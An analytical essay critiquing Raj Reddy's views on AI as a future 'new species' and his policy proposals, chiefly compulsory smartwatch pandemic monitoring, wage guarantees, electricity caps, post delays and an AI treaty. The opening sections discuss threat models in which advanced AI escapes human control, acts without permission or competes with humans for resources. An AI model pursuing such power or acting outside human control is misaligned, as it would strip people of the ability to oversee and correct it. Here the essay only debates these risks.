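Reddy's comparison with chimpanzees is not comforting. (He said humans evolved from them, but the two species share an ancestor.) Chimpanzees are endangered, largely because people have cut down their forests and hunted them, though without setting out to exterminate them. Chimpanzees have no way to make people stop. The AI researcher Stuart Russell has spent a decade on this problem of control. Russell (2023), in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, described it as how to keep power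 for ever over entities that will become more powerful than humans. Reddy's analogy assumes that humans will have lost that power and that whoever has it will show them goodwill.

So the argument depends on the second premise, that there will be no competition for resources. The report of the press conference gives no reason for it, and it is hard to see one. Humans with better tools still need food, land and somewhere to live, and AI needs electricity. When Quanta asked about AI's electricity use in 2024, Reddy called the problem temporary and said governments could limit how much of a country's power AI companies use. But a limit would be needed only if AI were competing with other users for that power.

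Eliezer Yudkowsky, who believes that advanced AI will probably kill everyone, told One Decision that the first modern humans, 50,000 years ago, had no rockets or nuclear weapons, but their intelligence let them acquire far more than they started with. A new species might therefore have no interest at first in what people have, but come to want it later. This does not prove that it would do harm, but Reddy cannot assume that its needs will stay separate from ours.

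His premises also don't fully support his conclusion. He said, "The same will be true with AI," after talking about people who use AI, and his argument is about how enhanced humans will treat other people. Those who fear runaway AI worry about systems that act without anyone's permission. Nobody would be using such a system to extend their own abilities, so his argument does not cover it.

### Thousands of years away?

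In 2024 Reddy wrote that the new species was "thousands of years away, if ever", further off than he had put it in 2016, although AI had advanced a great deal in between. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the abstract. If tools make Homo connecticus, and tools will soon let some people do a month's work in a day, the new species should arrive within decades. He may have meant a larger change by then, since he now wrote of the "transhuman and post-human", but he did not explain the difference.

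At the 2016 press conference, Reddy said that in the previous decade AI had achieved four or five things he had not expected in his lifetime, including the victory at Go. He still rejected the futurist Ray Kurzweil's prediction of a "singularity" in 30 to 50 years that would bring about the demise of today's humans.

Most of the 2016 panel agreed with him that machines would not take over soon. Sharkey said he was not very worried about a takeover, and wanted people to take responsibility for the robots they were already building. Jim Hendler, a computer scientist at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, thought the bigger issue was that people working with AI would outperform people working alone. Reddy wanted his cognition amplifiers to have this effect, but Hendler thought the "existential threat" was people's failure to use existing AI correctly.

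The evidence they relied on is out of date. In 2016 AI could beat people at a few things, such as chess and Go, but showed no sign of being better more generally. Language models can now attempt almost any task that people do at a desk. Reddy himself has told university teachers in India that AI models do very well in university-level exams for American school pupils, according to IIIT Hyderabad's *Prof Raj Reddy on the Future of Education* (February 2026). At the 2025 forum, three Spark Talks discussed superhuman AI that would come about partly through self-improvement, according to SciLogs (2025).

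Those talks were about machines, not a new species, so Reddy could be right that a new species is thousands of years away even if superhuman AI comes much sooner. But he also argued that people need not worry yet because the wait is so long, and that does not follow if machines could surpass humans long before then.

### What he has said about large language models

Reddy has said very little at Heidelberg about large language models, the systems that changed the debate about AI. In 2019 he credited language models with the last big gain on the school science exam. The forum's 2023 panel "Generative AI: Promises and Perils" asked whether such models reason or only match patterns, but he was not on it. His talk a year later had almost the same title, though its abstract does not mention these models. In the written accounts of the 2023 and 2024 forums, including his interviews, he never mentions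 large language models by name. In Griffin's report, Vint Cerf, one of the designers of the internet, discusses their tendency to produce false information.

He said more elsewhere, in his talk to the Indian teachers. According to IIIT Hyderabad, a university where he was founding chairman, he asked what happens when every student has an "Einstein in your pocket", a powerful model that runs on the student's own device. This is much like a cognition amplifier, but this time he added a warning: "AI models make mistakes. They hallucinate. You cannot simply trust them." He wanted universities to allow AI in exams and test whether students could find its errors.

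Reddy compared the future user to Chandragupta Maurya, an Indian king who was not the cleverest ruler but had a brilliant adviser, Chanakya. But a person must be able to judge advice to check it, and that gets harder as the adviser gets cleverer. A student can at least look for a second source, but someone who cannot read and hears the answer from a phone may have to trust it.

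## What would he have governments do?

Reddy wants governments to put a smartwatch on every wrist, protect the incomes of people who lose their jobs to AI, limit the electricity that AI companies use, hold back malicious posts, and negotiate an international agreement on AI. The smartwatch plan is his most detailed. He presented it in September 2020, when the pandemic had forced the forum online, and again in a three-minute Lightning talk in 2024.

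In the abstract of the 2020 lecture, *An AI Solution to Covid-19 Lockdown Problem*, Reddy wrote that he was not offering a solution to the coronavirus. He wanted to end lockdowns, which confine everyone because a few people are infectious. He put the infected at 2% of the population. The plan goes like this:

1. Everyone wears a smartwatch that measures symptoms such as temperature, oxygen level, heart rate, breathing rate and blood pressure.
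2. A machine-learning program uses these readings to classify each wearer as possibly infected or not.
3. The people it flags go into quarantine.
4. Everyone else carries on as normal.

Reddy thought it would be enough to use the watches to "reliably identify and quarantine a majority" of the infected. In 2024 he explained that the aim is to get R below one, not to zero, according to the transcript in TIB AV-Portal's *Lightning Talks*. R is the average number of people each infected person infects, and an outbreak shrinks when it is below one. Whether a majority is enough therefore depends on the virus. Quarantine has to prevent over two-thirds of infections if each case would otherwise lead to three more, but only a little over a third if each would lead to 1.5. But it can prevent only the infections that would have happened after the watch gave its warning.

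### 160 infected people and 980 healthy ones

Some invented figures show the main difficulty. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 people are infected (Reddy's 2%), and that the program catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 10% of the healthy. It would flag 160 infected people and 980 healthy ones, so only 14% of the people in quarantine would have the virus. The other 40 infected people would not be quarantined.

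That is still much better than a lockdown, since 1,140 people stay at home instead of 10,000, and a laboratory test could soon release most of the 980. But the watch checks again the next day, and if the false alarms fall at random, 77% of healthy people will get at least one within two weeks. Guardian angels have the same problem, but a false alarm from one does not confine anyone.

The figures also get worse when the virus is rare, as it is at the start of an outbreak, when finding infected people would help most. With only 10 infected people among the 10,000, the same program would flag 8 of them along with 999 healthy people.

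### What wearables have detected so far

The best evidence for Reddy's plan comes from a computer model. In *Terminating pandemics with smartwatches*, Vesinurm, Ndeffo-Mbah and colleagues (2025) estimated what would happen if people isolated themselves shortly after a watch detected an infection. In the model, R for seasonal flu fell from 1.28 to 0.74. When people cut their contacts by 75%, R also fell below one for pandemic flu and the delta variant of COVID-19. The model assumes that people isolate themselves, so it supports free watches at least as much as compulsory ones.

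The researchers relied on earlier studies to estimate how well watches detect illness. Hackaday's *Smartwatches Could Flatten the Curve of the Next Pandemic* (2025) gives the accuracy as 88% for COVID-19 and 90% for flu. But a single accuracy figure can mislead, because when 2% of people are infected, a program that never flags anyone is right 98% of the time.

Timing also matters, because a watch that warns of COVID-19 only a day before symptoms will miss much of the spread that Reddy wants to stop. According to Aalto University's *Study*, a press release about the model, 44% of COVID-19 infections spread several days before the person passing on the virus had symptoms. In a two-year study described in Tel Aviv University's *Can Smartwatches Prevent Pandemic Outbreaks?*, people wore smartwatches and answered daily questions about their health. The watch readings changed 73 hours before the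 first symptom of flu, but only 23 hours before that of COVID-19.

A large randomised trial in the Netherlands was much less encouraging. Zwiers, Brakenhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Remote early detection of SARS-CoV-2 infections using a wearable-based algorithm*, recruited 17,825 adults in 2021. All of them wore a bracelet at night, originally a fertility aid, that measured breathing, heart rate, skin temperature and blood flow, and all kept a diary of symptoms. A machine-learning program that used both the bracelet and the diary sent alerts to one group. The other group got alerts based on the diary alone. (The groups had swapped after three months, and the main results are from the second three months.)

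| Over three months | Bracelet and diary | Diary alone |
|---|---|---|
| Infected people who got an alert | 128 of 129 | 51 of 110 |
| Uninfected people who got an alert | 1,777 of 1,791 | 623 of 1,781 |

The program flagged nearly every infected person because it alerted nearly everyone. Of the people it alerted, 6.7% caught the virus, the same rate as in the whole group, so an alert did not indicate a higher risk of infection.

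The researchers also looked at single days, though for very few people. In one version of this analysis, with 17 people in the bracelet group, the program raised an alarm on 52% of the days counted as infected and 50% of the others, so it did about as well as random guessing.

Zwiers and colleagues acknowledged that false alarms contributed to one result that looks better. Among 27 infected people, the median first alert came seven days before the positive test, whereas with the diary alone it would have come on the day of the test. The researchers looked back only one week, so seven days was the maximum, and a program that raises the alarm every other day will often reach it by luck.

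They had set the program to miss as few infections as possible, including those without symptoms. A stricter setting would cause fewer false alarms but miss more cases. In an earlier study of 1,163 people in Liechtenstein, the same bracelet detected 68% of infections two days before symptoms, but the study had no control group. An economic evaluation of the Dutch trial found that the bracelet and its program would probably not be worth the cost for the general population.

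The trial had another problem that bears on Reddy's plan. Only 21% of the volunteers met the conditions for the main analysis, which included using both the bracelet and the diary at least 60% of the time. If people who signed up for a study during a pandemic often failed to use them that much, the general public is unlikely to use them more by choice.

### Must everyone wear one?

Reddy would make the watch compulsory. In 2024 he called it "like a passport" and said anyone who wanted to move about would need a watch with at least a day's readings. At the same forum, he told Quanta Magazine that boarding a bus or a plane during a pandemic would require "a clean passport on your watch".

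He wants the public to pay for the watches, as it does for roads and water. He told Quanta that a watch would cost $100 or less, of which the wearer would pay $10. For about 340 million Americans, the government's share would be around $31 billion. In the Lightning talk, he put the cost much higher, at a tenth of the $2 trillion to $3 trillion he said the last pandemic cost the US economy. That would be $200 billion to $300 billion. Nauka govori, also reporting from the 2024 forum, described the plan as financially unfeasible even for the United States alone.

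Even $300 billion would be a bargain if it prevented a loss of $3 trillion. But many people stay at home during a pandemic without being ordered to, so ending lockdowns would not prevent the whole loss. Reddy also expects the next pandemic in 10 to 20 years, and any watches that governments buy now will have worn out by then.

When Quanta asked about authoritarian governments, he replied, "Nobody says requiring a driver's license is authoritarian," and made the same point about passports. The comparison has limits. A driver's license shows that someone once passed a test, whereas the watch would report on its wearer's body every night. Most people show a passport only when they cross a border, but they would need a clear reading from the watch each morning to take the bus to work.

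He then said that the ban on abortion in some US states was "an authoritarian rule to me", but that a democratic system had made it. This weakens his case, because it means that a law can be both democratic and authoritarian, as compulsory watches might be. He also planned to meet leaders in Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, two non-democracies that he thought might require watches in the next pandemic.

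His position on privacy is harder to follow. He told Quanta that a "visionary leader" would say, "you have to give us access to your watch's data", with eminent scientists guaranteeing that it was anonymous and not misused. Moments later he added that "data is shared only by opting in". But people who cannot board a bus without sharing their readings have not freely opted in. He may have meant that the health check would be compulsory and any other use of the data voluntary, though he did not explain.

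Anonymity causes a similar problem. Officials can use anonymous readings to see where an outbreak is growing, but they cannot quarantine someone without knowing who it is. The watch could instead classify the readings itself and show only a green or red signal, so no readings would leave the watch. That would protect privacy fairly well, but it would prevent the large-scale data collection Reddy wants. In 2020 he wrote that "routine monitoring of all the people on the Planet" would help to predict and prevent most illnesses, and in 2024 he told Nauka govori that AI needs health data from millions of people, including X-rays and MRI scans.

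Shwetak Patel, a laureate who works on health technology, also spoke at the 2020 forum. The Computing Research Association's *What Role Can Computing Play in Battling the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020), a report on his talk, advises researchers to decide how they will use data before they collect it. They should check that the data does what they expect, ask whether its value outweighs the loss of privacy, and tell users what will happen to it. The Dutch bracelet would fail the privacy test because its alert gives people no information, so it has no value to outweigh their loss of privacy.

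Christoph Pöppe's German post about Reddy's lecture received 37 comments on the forum's SciLogs blog, while the nine other posts on the same page, all in English, received six in total. Lockdowns were a pressing concern for readers in September 2020, and writing in German may also have drawn more comments. The number of comments does not show how many readers liked the idea.

### Ten years' pay for displaced workers

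Reddy's other proposals come from interviews at the 2024 forum, and he gave each only a few sentences. He told Quanta that governments should require that workers displaced by AI keep earning as much as before for ten years, after which the amount could gradually fall to 50%. If companies object that social policy is not their job, he would have governments tax them more and use the money to move people into essential work. His examples were making and installing solar cells for villages without power, and teaching sustainable farming to young people in Mali.

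If AI increases the world's output tenfold, as Reddy forecasts, there will be plenty of money for this. Deciding who qualifies is harder. If an insurance company replaces 500 clerks with AI, the clerks have a clear claim and the company can pay. But if a new company that uses AI instead of clerks drives the insurer out of business, the clerks have still lost their jobs to AI, and their employer has no money left to pay them. A general tax would cover them, but somebody would still have to separate them from people who lost their jobs for other reasons. And a graduate whom nobody hires because AI does the junior work has no previous salary to guarantee.

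To carry out Reddy's guarantee, governments would at least need to know how many jobs AI has replaced. In November 2025, US senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which would make large companies report to the Department of Labor any layoffs caused by AI. The bill is far more modest than Reddy's plan because it offers laid-off workers no money.

### A limit on electricity

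Reddy would tell companies that use more than a certain percentage of the electricity a country generates, "tough luck, you're not gonna get any more power." He expects they would then cut waste, since everybody processes the same data over and over, and a slightly worse model may be good enough. He did not give the percentage or make clear whether it would apply to each company or to all of them together. If it applied to each, ten companies could stay just under the limit and still use a large share of the country's electricity between them.

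A company could also avoid a national limit by building its next data centre abroad, which would move the demand without reducing it. And an annual percentage doesn't reflect when the power is used, though a data centre does much less harm at night, when there is power to spare, than on a hot afternoon, when many people are running air conditioning.

Under Texas's Senate Bill 6, passed in June 2025, the grid operator can have very large new customers, such as data centres, disconnected in an emergency. This protects homes and hospitals when power is short, but it gives companies less reason than Reddy's limit would to build models that need less electricity.

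### Holding back malicious posts

Reddy told Nauka govori that posts "deemed malicious or problematic" might have to wait a week or two, and that some should never appear. Social networks that published malicious content would face penalties. These measures go well beyond the existing mechanisms he relied on in his abstract for that year's Spark session at the Heidelberg Laureate Forum.

The delay is the most dangerous part of the proposal. Somebody would have to judge each post before the public could see it, and in the last week of an election campaign a week's delay is the same as a ban. A government could hold back a true report of corruption until after the vote. Releasing it later would not undo the damage, just as Reddy complains that retracting a false story does not. Penalties would make this worse, because a network penalized for publishing bad posts but not for blocking good ones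 will block too many.

The Take It Down Act, which became US law in May 2025, is much narrower. It gives platforms 48 hours from a valid request to remove sexual images, including those made with AI, that were published without the consent of the person shown. Moderators can apply it without deciding whether a political claim is true. But an image can spread widely in 48 hours, so the law does not prevent the early damage that worries Reddy.

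### An agreement like the nuclear treaties

Reddy admitted that regulating such content worldwide would be difficult. He pointed out that countries had already made agreements on nuclear arms and nuclear testing, and said one on AI was possible "with a lot of effort and negotiations". Nauka govori does not report what he thought an AI agreement should forbid.

A treaty is of little use if nobody can tell who is breaking it. Seismometers can detect an underground nuclear explosion from thousands of kilometres away, and inspectors can count missiles, but an AI model is a file that anyone who has it can copy. Training the largest models takes huge numbers of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, so inspectors might be able to check a treaty that covered only those models. But Reddy was talking about malicious content when he proposed the agreement, and inspectors could not check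 a treaty against fake videos, which people can make on a home computer.

The nuclear treaties are also in poor shape. New START, the last one limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026. On AI, the United Nations General Assembly decided in August 2025 to set up an international scientific panel and a regular dialogue between governments. These may help countries agree on the facts, but neither can stop a country from building anything.
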